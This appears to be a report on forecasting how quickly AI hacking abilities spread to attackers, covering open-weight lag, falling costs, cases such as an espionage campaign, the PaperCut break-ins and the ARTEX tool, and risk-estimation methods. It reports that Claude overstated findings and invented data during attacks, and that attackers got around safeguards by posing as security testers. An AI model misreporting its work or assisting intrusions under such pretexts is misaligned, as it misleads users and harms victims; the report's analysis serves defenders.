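Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which leaves less time for such attacks than Firefox's earlier gap of about 19 days. But several days can still pass between a published fix and the next release, and GLM-5.3 needed two days at most.

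### When attackers can afford it

An attacker who can download a model but can't afford to run it doesn't yet have the capability. In AISI's price comparison, a 100-million-token run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. These are the developers' advertised prices, and other companies hosting the models may charge more or less.

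A cheap run is not necessarily a cheap success. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older. AISI therefore also compared the cost of tasks that both models in a pair always solved:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

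Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That is about 2.4-fold in four months, close to the cost difference between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2. The cost fell about 45-fold from Opus 4.5 to DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later.

If costs keep falling 13-fold a year, a capability that now costs C will be affordable on a budget of B after 12 × ln(C/B) / ln 13 months. A tenfold reduction takes about 11 months, so an exploit that costs $10,000 today would cost $1,000 by then. The 13-fold rate is estimated from benchmark scores, and long attacks may not get cheaper at the same rate. The costs of finding targets and testing an exploit may not fall with the price of AI at all.

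Attackers who want complete privacy face a further delay, because they need a model that runs on their own hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, which few individuals own, and most users of such a model rent machines or pay a hosting company. A hosting company could in principle monitor its customers, although none stopped Epoch AI's Firefox tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards catch up with the best AI systems within a year. If hacking ability follows that pattern, models as capable as Mythos Preview was in April 2026 would run on personal computers by about April 2027.

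### Whether the lag gives defenders enough time

AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others have the same abilities without the same safeguards. Fasano and colleagues say the limited release of Mythos Preview gave defenders such a head start, which they used to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Anthropic has an interest in this account because it chose the limited release and competes with Z.ai.

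Uren thinks that trying to keep dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should focus on improving security. This is a strong argument against relying on restricted access permanently, but a temporary delay can still be useful. Uren's example of the hacker is a more serious objection, because commercial models were already good enough for those break-ins, so the open-weight lag gave the victims no time to prepare.

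When only restricted models have an ability, whether the lag before open models catch up is long enough depends on how much time defenders need. Suppose evaluators report an ability two weeks after a closed model's release, and maintainers then need the full 135 days that Carlini and colleagues allow to fix the flaws the model finds. The last fixes would come 149 days after the release. An open model would arrive about four weeks before them if the lag is four months, and about nine weeks after them if it is seven. The 2026 estimates for hacking therefore don't establish whether this work would finish in time.

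Defenders who use the time well also publish more fixes, and each one opens a patch gap. The lag is most useful for software whose makers can distribute fixes quickly and automatically, as browser makers do. It is much less useful to an organisation that needs years to replace old equipment.

### What could change the lag

Developers of open models can lengthen the lag by delaying the release of weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, which is short compared with a lag of several months.

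Limits on computer chips might lengthen the lag further. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quotes Pukar Hamal, the chief executive of a security company, who says that China lacks the most advanced chips and the vast amounts of data needed to build a competitive model. That is one executive's opinion, and the hacking lag narrowed between AISI's 2025 and 2026 measurements despite any shortage. Chips also can't be the only cause of the lag, because the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind by Raschka's measure when it was released in December, much further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro had been a month earlier.

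Specialised training can shorten the lag for a particular skill. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by having it practise hacking tasks. An open-model developer could therefore catch up in hacking while remaining well behind in general ability. Better use of existing models would also shorten the lag. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models it tested, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. Uren says security researchers are getting better at finding flaws with open models that are weaker than the best closed ones.

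Developers of closed models can also change the measured lag by keeping models private for longer. Raschka counts from a closed model's public release and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer demonstrates an ability internally in January, releases the model in April, and an open model matches it in July, the measured lag is three months, but six months have passed since the demonstration. A forecast that starts from a demonstration should therefore add to the published lag any time the developer keeps the model private.

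## How soon attackers have used AI capabilities once they had them

In April 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois published *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, an early demonstration that an AI model could attack known software flaws without human help. When given the public descriptions of 15 flaws, GPT-4 exploited 13 of them at least once in five attempts, though only about 40% of its attempts succeeded. It exploited just one without the descriptions. In June 2024 the same group reported that several agents working together could exploit some flaws without a description.

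Real attackers took much longer to do the same. The table pairs five cases with an earlier published demonstration of a similar ability.

| Case | When attackers acted | Earlier demonstration | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude | by mid-September 2025 | known flaws, April 2024 | about 17 months |
| AI-run attacks on known flaws, all of which failed | 7 May 2026 | known flaws, April 2024 | about 25 months |
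| Zero-day exploit for an administration tool | by 11 May 2026 | flaws without descriptions, June 2024 | at most 23 months |
| PaperCut campaign | 31 August 2026 | known flaws, April 2024 | about 28 months |
| Tool that turns patches into exploits | by mid-November 2026 | exploits from Firefox fixes, June 2026 | at most 5 months |

The intervals depend heavily on which demonstration each attack is paired with. If the PaperCut campaign is paired with Anthropic's June 2026 tests on Firefox fixes, its interval falls from 28 months to less than three. The table also leaves out demonstrations that no known attack has followed, so an average of its intervals would be too short.

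### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic attributes them to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which got around Claude's safeguards and used the model for 80% to 90% of the work while people set the strategy. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals first reported ‘AI-orchestrated cyber espionage’ campaign using Claude* (2025). Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, suspended the accounts and published its findings on 13 November.

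It is unclear what the 80–90% refers to. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* points out that Anthropic's full report applies the figure to "tactical operations", while its website applies it to the whole campaign. If every step took a person equally long, automating 80–90% of the steps would let the same staff run five to ten times as many attacks. But people still made the strategic decisions, which may take longer than most steps, so the real gain could be much smaller. The figure also doesn't measure success, because Claude could do 90% of the work on an intrusion that failed.

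Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work. It also presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked to see logs of the campaign. The request is reasonable, since the main evidence came from Anthropic's own service and outsiders could hardly check it. Tentler also wondered why the model would give attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when it was so often unhelpful to everyone else. This objection is fairly weak, because the errors and the few successes suggest that the attackers got unreliable help too.

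Bob Rudis of the security firm GreyNoise accepted that, for a very small fraction of attackers, AI speeds up attacks and probably cuts labour costs, but he saw no meaningful new threat. He was right that the methods were familiar, and Britain's NCSC was still making the same point about AI-assisted attacks a year later. But the number of attackers using AI seems to have grown faster than their methods changed. By early November 2026, researchers had found more than 1,600 control panels for one AI hacking tool exposed on the internet, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). Some of these may belong to legitimate security testers.

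The espionage campaign also came before models could complete comparable work alone in tests. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network, until Mythos Preview did in April 2026, about seven months after Anthropic caught the group. In the real attacks, people could make up for what the model lacked, so an evaluator who waited for a model to succeed unaided before expecting misuse would have been too late.

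### An AI-built exploit and a failed AI attack

Google had high confidence that the criminals behind the zero-day exploit it reported in May 2026 had used an AI model both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. According to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*, the evidence in the code included an invented severity score, tutorial-style notes, and the neat textbook formatting typical of language models. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model for the exploit. The article also says the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, which ordinary scanners tend to miss and language models can spot, but human researchers find such mistakes too.

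The group planned a mass attack. Google prevented it by finding the flaw first, though the group's own errors probably helped stop it. The case shows that criminals had the ability by May 2026, but not that they had used it to do harm.

That same month, an AI agent run by a hacker in Zhuhai, China, failed at what should have been an easier job. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the record of a session on 7 May. The agent, which used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, picked products with known flaws, downloaded published exploits and looked for systems to attack. Every attempt failed because the systems it found had settings that blocked the exploits. The hacker, working by hand on other known flaws, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 further systems.

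Fang and colleagues gave GPT-4 targets they knew were vulnerable, whereas this agent had to find its own. Unit 42 thinks the agent failed narrowly and would have succeeded against systems with weaker settings. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against such attacks, but the small size of the search gives Unit 42's view some support. The agent sampled only about 100 of the 25,209 Chinese systems it had identified as running one of the products, so a longer search might have found one it could exploit.

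### The PaperCut campaign

Less than four months later, agents using a DeepSeek model broke into hundreds of organisations. Their target was PaperCut, a program that many schools and businesses use to manage printing. GreyNoise reconstructed the timing:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August 2026 | PaperCut's maker publishes a security advisory |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker sets up an empty workspace |
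| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in at a real victim, in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full control of that victim's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The mass campaign starts and reaches 11 organisations in 26 seconds |
| 1 September, 23:12 | More than 223 servers compromised |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

The attacker went from an empty workspace to a first victim in just under four hours, and the whole campaign took a little over two days. Nobody knows how long the same attacker would have needed without AI. Starting work four days after an advisory is not unusual. Even before capable AI models existed, attackers often exploited new flaws within a day or a week.

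Other attackers had already exploited these flaws. PaperCut (2026) was investigating attacks on its customers when it issued the advisory, and Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) classes the flaws as zero-days. The AI-assisted work began on 31 August, the day CISA added both flaws to its catalogue, according to the security firm Beazley Security (2026). Measures of time to exploit would therefore be the same without the AI campaign.

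The attacker was much less successful after breaking in:

| Stage reached | Number | Share of compromised servers |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 440 | 100% |
| Login details collected | 280 | 64% |
| System or network secrets taken | 147 | 33% |
| Full control of the network | 12 | 3% |

The 440 servers belonged to 395 organisations that GreyNoise could name, in 48 countries, and to others that it could not identify. Education accounted for 204 of the servers, probably because so many schools use PaperCut.

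The attacker gained full control at only 12 organisations, but defences did not necessarily prevent it at the others. GreyNoise attributes delays of several days at some victims to the attacker's inaction. Where the attacker gained full control, it took 5 to 144 minutes. Eight of the 12 were among the 78 organisations the attacker entered in the first hour of the mass campaign, a success rate of about 10%. The attacker may have concentrated on those early victims, or they may have been easier to take over.

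How much harm the attack has done so far is also uncertain. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker meant to pass the access on to others or use it for data theft or ransom. Earlier break-ins through PaperCut have led to extortion, and stolen login details can be useful long after an attack. But GreyNoise and its partners worked around the clock to notify victims, which may have cut off some of the access before anyone used it. In such a case, a forecaster should record at least the dates of the first break-in, which is known to the minute, and the first serious loss, which may not have happened yet.

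*Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, published on 9 September by a second security firm, Blackpoint, found no new technique in the campaign. AI mainly saved the attacker labour by helping to develop tools, sort failures by cause, fix errors and try again. One of the attacker's files listed 291 failed targets, but on 60 of them the attacker's code had run and only the next step had failed. The attacker's software kept successful results and could retry the remaining targets for up to 100 rounds. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated that an attack that keeps its progress after a failure has far better odds of success than one that must start again.

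The two firms describe the human role differently. GreyNoise told SC Media that the agents did the overwhelming majority of tasks on their own, with a handful of apparent human interruptions (*PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*). Blackpoint writes that the campaign is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation, because nothing it recovered shows a model, without people, finding a new flaw, choosing hundreds of targets and attacking them. Both can be right, since a person can make a few important decisions and leave thousands of small tasks to agents.

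The agents didn't always do what the attacker wanted. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, yet 20 of the 440 compromised servers were in those countries. Ordinary defences such as Cloudflare's web firewall also stopped the attack in at least one case.

### From a working tool to misuse

ARTEX, the tool behind the 1,600 exposed control panels, gives a clearer measure of how fast attackers adopt something that works. It is a free program that connects to a language model to plan and carry out intrusions, though its developer said it was meant for authorised security testing. According to the FBI, the developer released it in July 2026 and attackers had begun misusing it by August. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) gives August as the release date. On either account, attackers were misusing it less than two months after its release,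 and possibly within days.

This is far shorter than the 17 to 28 months between the April 2024 demonstration and the first three attacks paired with it in the table. It probably took most of that longer period for models and tools to become good enough, and relatively little of it for attackers to adopt them.

Some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, the attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. European Commission staff first detected an attack on 22 October. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, writes that it reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other personnel services for more than ten days, partly because the Commission took several services offline as a defence. The Commission found no evidence of a broad breach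 of staff data and knew of no ransom demand.

The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse. This came too late to stop its use, because copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remained available.

Attackers did not wait for the best open-weight model. The FBI reports that they mostly ran ARTEX with DeepSeek's Flash models, which are capable and cheap and did not noticeably resist requests presented as security testing. The PaperCut attacker also used a DeepSeek model. These cases fit Saxe's argument that ordinary criminals gain most from an AI agent they can use freely for many tasks. They also make it harder to attribute the autumn rise in attacks to GLM-5.3, whose weights were released just before the rise began.

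The AI researcher Nathan Lambert treated GLM-5.3 as a test of the warnings about Mythos-level models. More than a month after its release, Lambert saw little public evidence of change and concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had become open-weight in April. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed, which some called "Black October". On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier view, but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. The wave doesn't prove the warnings right, because a disclosed flaw is not an attack. One quiet month was not strong evidence against them either, because attackers need time to act and investigators need time to report.

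The patch-to-exploit tool has the shortest interval in the table, at five months or less. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported on 17 November that Google had found an AI framework designed to analyse security patches and generate exploits from them. Its makers may have had it before Epoch AI published its own successful test on Firefox patches at the end of October. They may even have started before Anthropic's June tests, in which case the misuse came before the demonstration.

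### Whether attacks have become more common

Individual cases can't show whether AI has increased the total number of attacks, and official statements give a mixed picture. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) says that, as of 22 September, software makers had issued patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC gave a similar account on 3 November, but three weeks later it reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

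These statements can both be true if attackers have started using AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway. For example, if there are 100 attacks a month and the number involving AI rises from 5 to 40, AI-assisted attacks increase eightfold but the total stays the same. The NCSC's description is consistent with this, because it found that the tools gave attackers nothing that a typical attacker could not already get. But it also found that the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which should eventually raise the total.

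Martin reports that the NCSC considers the current tools noisy and so easy to detect. Defenders are therefore probably catching a fairly large share of these attacks. The agency warns that future tools may be stealthier. If they are, the number of recorded attacks could fall while the actual number rises.

On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the bureau named neither the agencies attacked nor the culprits. CISA said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Neither agency gave a number that could be compared with earlier months. Such campaigns began before October, since the FBI dated misuse of ARTEX to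 August in its November alert.

Google's yearly counts of exploited zero-days show no increase up to the end of 2025. Google recorded 90 in 2025 and 98 in 2023. That difference is too small to show a fall, because a gap of eight or more would occur by chance over half the time if the underlying rate were the same in both years. The monthly count rose in 2026, but AI-assisted attacks were not necessarily the cause.

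Zero-day counts are a poor measure of this kind of misuse because they are based on the number of flaws rather than the number of victims. The two PaperCut flaws would count as two zero-days whether the AI campaign had hit 440 servers or none. Attacks on old flaws or badly configured systems don't affect the count. To see whether AI is increasing harm, analysts would need to count affected organisations and record how far each intrusion got.

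### What the record misses

AI companies mostly see misuse of their own services. Anthropic caught the espionage group because it used Claude. Google was able to disable the infrastructure behind PromptSpy, malware for Android phones, after finding that it relied on Google's Gemini model. The hacker in Zhuhai also tried OpenAI's tools. OpenAI's safeguards blocked some requests and led the company to disable an account that it believes was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 learned of the attacks run with DeepSeek because the AI agent accidentally put the hacker's files on the open internet.

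Blackpoint also worked from files that the PaperCut attacker had left exposed. Two of the most detailed accounts of AI-assisted attacks thus exist because attackers or their agents made mistakes. Someone who runs an open-weight model on private hardware and leaves no files exposed may never appear in the record. If careful attackers are also the more skilled ones, the record understates how much attackers achieve with AI as well as how many use it.

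Even when investigators find an attack, they may not be able to tell whether AI was involved. The invented severity score and tutorial-style notes in the May exploit would have been easy to delete, and without them Google would have had much less evidence of AI use. Now that investigators are looking for AI tools, they may also describe an attack as AI-driven when the AI did little. The European Commission called its incident an "AI-generated cyber campaign" without naming the tool. POLITICO reported that the EU's incident response team had identified ARTEX.

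Accounts of an attack's outcome can vary too. According to the FBI's alert, an attack on a backup service enabled access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. In Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a copy of the alert published six days later, the attack resulted only in "attempted sign-ins" to those systems. The FBI may have corrected its text. Until someone confirms that the attackers got in, a forecaster should count these as attempts.

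Companies that sell AI or security products have a commercial reason to describe attacks as new and alarming, as Rudis remarked about Anthropic's report. This inflates the reported number and severity of attacks. Victims often have reasons to say nothing, which lowers both, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

Reports also lag behind attacks by varying amounts. Blackpoint published within ten days of the start of the PaperCut work. The European Commission took four weeks to confirm the attack on it, Anthropic published about two months after detecting the espionage campaign, and the FBI's ARTEX alert came more than two months after the first known misuse. A lack of reports from the past two or three months is therefore only weak evidence that there were no attacks.

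## Combining the evidence into an estimate

Before estimating how long hackers will need, an analyst must specify the hackers, the use and the target. The non-profit SaferAI built nine models of AI-enabled cyberattacks that do this. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) defines each attack by an actor, a target and a vector, which is the sequence of steps that leads to the harm. In one scenario, a criminal group at the third of five skill levels breaks into a small company through software exposed to the internet, then steals and encrypts its data.

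For the Firefox exploits, a forecaster needs at least two separate statements:

- By a given date, anyone can download a model that builds a working exploit for the current version of Firefox, with its normal protections on and no human help.
- By a given date, there is published evidence that criminals have used an AI-built exploit against people with an up-to-date browser.

### From ranges to a date

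Each interval between the demonstration and the outcome needs a range, preferably from several people. Murray and colleagues used the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first works alone to give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The experts then discuss their reasons in a workshop and revise their figures alone.

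This is slow. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, nine of whom took part, and one scenario required 50 estimates from each. Somebody also has to check the answers. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure without it, and the expert seems to have overlooked the starting value. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Intervals in months are also quantities with no upper limit, so forecasters should expect wide disagreement about them.

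Suppose a group settles on these figures, in months:

| Interval | Shortest | Most likely | Longest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model becomes good enough | 1 | 6 | 30 | 9.2 |
| Attackers get such a model | 0 | 4 | 10 | 4.3 |
| Attackers use it and somebody reports it | 1 | 3 | 18 | 5.2 |

The averages come from a standard formula, (shortest + 4 × most likely + longest) ÷ 6, which is part of the method Murray and colleagues use for quantities. The most likely values add up to 13 months but the averages to almost 19, because each interval can overrun by more than it can fall short. A forecaster who adds up everyone's best guesses will therefore tend to predict too early a date.

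Adding the three shortest values gives 2 months, and adding the three longest gives 58. This range is too wide because the intervals are unlikely to all be at their shortest or all at their longest. A Monte Carlo simulation gives a better range by drawing a value for each interval, adding them up, and repeating this thousands of times. If the intervals are independent, about 80% of the totals in this example will fall between 11 and 27 months, with a median of about 18.

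The intervals may not be independent, since slow progress in AI would lengthen both the first and the second. Murray and colleagues partly allow for such links by taking all the values in each draw from the same expert. An expert who expects everything to take a long time then produces some very long totals, which widens the range.

The intervals also overlap in practice, so adding them overestimates the total time. The espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025 was using Claude for most of its work about seven months before any model could finish a comparable attack alone. Attackers need only one way to get a model. If they have a 30% chance of getting it through resold access within three months, and a 40% chance of getting it as an open-weight model in the same period, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 58%, provided the two are independent.

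Finally, the misuse may never happen. Mass attacks using Spectre, for example, seem not to have happened so far. If the forecaster puts the chance that misuse never happens at 20%, the probability of misuse by any given time shrinks by a fifth. The chance of misuse within 27 months falls from 90% to 72%, and the point at which misuse becomes more likely than not moves from about 18 months to about 20.

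Forecasters should also state in advance which observations would change their estimate. For the Firefox exploits, a closed model that succeeded with the sandbox on would shorten the estimate, and faster delivery of Mozilla's fixes would lengthen it.

### What published risk models can supply

Murray and colleagues calculate expected damage per year by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They connect these factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain quantities depend on which others. To account for AI, they feed a model's results on two hacking benchmarks into the network. Experts estimate in advance how each factor would change if a model could solve tasks up to a given difficulty, so a new test result can update the damage estimate without consulting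 the experts again. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes the same kind of network for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of autumn 2025 raised the expected damage. Expected damage fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, but both results are doubtful. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario. For the others, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts, and the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than they started with. A narrower range can leave out rare, very expensive outcomes, which lowers the average even if AI helps the attackers. In the one scenario both groups assessed, the human experts expected much larger increases in damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using their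 exact numbers for decisions.

The models also contain no dates. They assume attackers already have full access to the AI, and they leave out any response by defenders. They are therefore most useful for estimating what happens after the capability has spread, and a forecaster has to add the time it takes to spread.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adds a factor for access. The factor is 1 for a model on public sale, lower for a restricted model, and possibly higher for an open-weight one. Under the paper's central assumptions, a model at Mythos Preview's level could have no more than about 1.5% of the exposure of a public release if the additional harm is to stay below $1 billion a year. This implies that a public release would cause about $67 billion of additional harm a year.

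Anterola and colleagues stress that the inputs are their own illustrative assumptions. The result also scales with the total cost of cybercrime, which they put at $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That range alone would put the additional harm anywhere from about $13 billion to $133 billion. It also makes the prediction hard to test, because an extra $67 billion would raise the total by 13%, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in the total.

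Numbers like these are easy to misread when they are quoted without their explanation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little specific guidance on how to present AI risk estimates without hiding the uncertainty in a simplified score. Giving the range and the inputs beside the headline figure at least lets readers see which assumption they disagree with.

### Safety margins in developers' frameworks

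AI developers face a version of the same problem, because a model can become dangerous between two rounds of testing. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google also sets lower alert thresholds, so that it should know if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google may test more often or move the thresholds if AI progress makes this buffer too small.

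The faster models improve, the larger the buffer needs to be. Suppose full assessments are six months apart and new safeguards take three months to put in place. Models could then improve for nine months before the safeguards are ready. If time horizons double every 8 months, the alert should go off when a model reaches 46% of the critical time horizon. If they double every 4.7 months, it should go off at 27%. This kind of buffer would not have helped with the abrupt jump on AISI's Zero Energy network.

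Developers also disagree about what to measure. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI defines its "High" level for hacking by what a model can do, while Google defines its threshold by the additional harm that might result. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google's. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no threshold for hacking, so there was none to apply to the Firefox result a month later.

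Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum under which developers would have to strengthen their safeguards once a model could complete the simulated network The Last Ones within 100 million tokens. To keep one lucky run from triggering the rule, it applies only when the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. But a single success meets that condition, since one success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%. The rule is therefore a good early warning but doesn't protect against luck. Requiring a lower end above 5% would take three successes in ten.

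### The Firefox estimate from March 2026

A forecaster in March 2026 knew that Opus 4.6, released in February, had produced two exploits in several hundred attempts, at about $2,000 each and with the browser's sandbox off. AISI's published doubling time for hacking was 8 months, and Peters had estimated about five. Epoch AI put the average open-weight lag at three months for general ability. Depending on how good a model has to be, these figures give very different dates for an open-weight model with the skill:

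| Assumption | Time for closed models to improve | Open-weight lag | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success needed, 8-month doubling | 37 months | 3 months | June 2029 |
| 80% success needed, 5-month doubling | 23 months | 3 months | April 2028 |
| Occasional cheap success is enough | none | 3 months | May 2026 |

The first two rows use Ord's half-life model to convert a 0.5% success rate into doublings. None of the dates includes the time a model would need to get past the sandbox, for which the forecaster had no figure. The evidence in March therefore supported a range at least three years wide, starting within a few months. A forecast based only on the first row would have been June 2029.

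On 7 April Anthropic reported Mythos Preview's 181 exploits. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 came out at the end of August, and it got past Firefox's normal protections in the test Epoch AI published in October. Anyone could therefore download the capability less than seven months after Opus 4.6 came out, compared with the 40 months in the first row.

Nearly all of the error came from estimating that closed models would need 37 months to improve, when they needed about two. The open-weight lag, counted from the Mythos Preview announcement to the release of GLM-5.3, was almost five months, somewhat longer than the estimated three. The trend was too slow, but requiring 80% reliability was also a mistake, because an attacker who can easily discard failed exploits does not need a reliable model. Epoch AI's test did not establish that GLM-5.3 succeeds 80% of the time either.

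The third row did better. GLM-5.2, which roughly matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks, came out in June, a month later than the row predicts. Anthropic's March post also did better with its unquantified judgement that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them was unlikely to last, so an informed opinion can be more accurate than an extrapolation that looks more rigorous.

Revising the estimate on 7 April would have corrected most of the error. The forecaster could have set the first interval to zero, leaving only the three-month lag and giving a date in early July. That date would have been less than two months too early, whereas the March estimate was almost three years too late.

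The second statement, about real attacks on browser users, is harder to score. Two of the best-documented cases of AI-assisted exploitation involved an administration tool and PaperCut's print-management software. Neither counts, because breaking into a modern browser is a different and usually harder job. Someone could still have attacked browser users with an AI-built exploit without investigators noticing the attack or the AI's part in it. The forecaster should leave the date of first misuse open rather than use the date of an easier attack.

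### How forecasters have done

Like most forecasts of AI progress, the Firefox extrapolation was too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the things they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

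Some forecasts missed by a wide margin. Most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon on METR's tasks to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

Forecasts for 2025 alone were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the actual score of 40.7%. Forecasters most underestimated progress in hacking. They expected a score of 62% on Cybench, one of the two hacking benchmarks in the SaferAI models, but AI models scored 82%.

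Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends, but the fast trend continued. Todd also paid too little attention to small improvements at low scores. Progress was following a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% was as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a 0.5% success rate in a Firefox test could easily make the same mistake.

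This record justifies using the faster trend as the central case, but not shortening every estimate by a fixed amount. The forecasts all covered the same 18 months, and most depended on whether one trend would continue. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same forecasters would probably have overestimated progress on nearly everything.

The forecasting record also doesn't carry over directly to harm. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted little effect on GDP and employment by now, even though the models were much better than they had expected. Virus Bulletin was right to expect little malware using Spectre, but other forecasts of misuse have missed in both directions. OpenAI's worries about GPT-2 in 2019 were years early, while models like Mythos Preview became widely available sooner than Anthropic's staff expected.

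Those are a few remembered cases rather than a scored set, so they can't show which error is more common, but they do suggest estimating each interval separately. Forecasters have good reason to shorten their estimates of how long models will take to improve, and some reason to do the same for how long attackers will take to get them. The time before attackers cause serious harm depends on profit, effort and defences, and past underestimates of benchmark scores are very weak evidence about it.

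### Common mistakes

Four mistakes are common enough to check for in any estimate of this kind.

- Using one headline average as the forecast. The sign is a single number with no range, often borrowed from a statistic about something else. Anyone who applied Mandiant's average of −7 days to an AI demonstration would conclude that the attacks came a week before it.
- Adding the stages as if each had to wait for the last. The sign is a total that is exactly the sum of the parts.
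- Confusing a capability with a campaign. Murray and colleagues separate an attack on one target from a campaign that tries to reach hundreds or thousands. A forecast has this fault if it doesn't give a number of victims, so that both a laboratory result and a worldwide attack would make it come true.
- Never revising the estimate. The sign is a date on the forecast that is older than the newest important model.

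### When being late costs more than being early

Preparing too late for a dangerous capability usually does more harm than preparing too early. This is a reason to act sooner, but not to report a higher probability than the evidence supports.

A precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 5%. If an evaluator believes the chance is 10%, her honest estimate already justifies the precaution. If she believes it is 2% but reports 6% to be safe, the organisation will spend money that would do more good elsewhere. The problem gets worse if her manager, unaware that she has added a margin, adds another. Nobody can check her calibration afterwards either, because she never recorded her real estimate.

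The same reasoning gives a date for being ready. If each month of unnecessary preparation causes a loss of E and each month without protection causes a loss of L, the expected loss is lowest if preparations finish when the chance that misuse has begun reaches E/(E + L). That chance is 50% if the two losses are equal and 10% if L is nine times E.

In the example with three intervals and a 20% chance that misuse never happens, the 50% point comes after about 20 months and the 10% point after about 12. Two organisations that accept the same forecast can therefore have good reasons to be ready eight months apart. The formula assumes that costs build up steadily. If most of the damage would come in the first few days, as in a mass attack on unpatched machines, the right date is earlier than the one the formula gives.

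## Deciding what to publish, whom to warn and when

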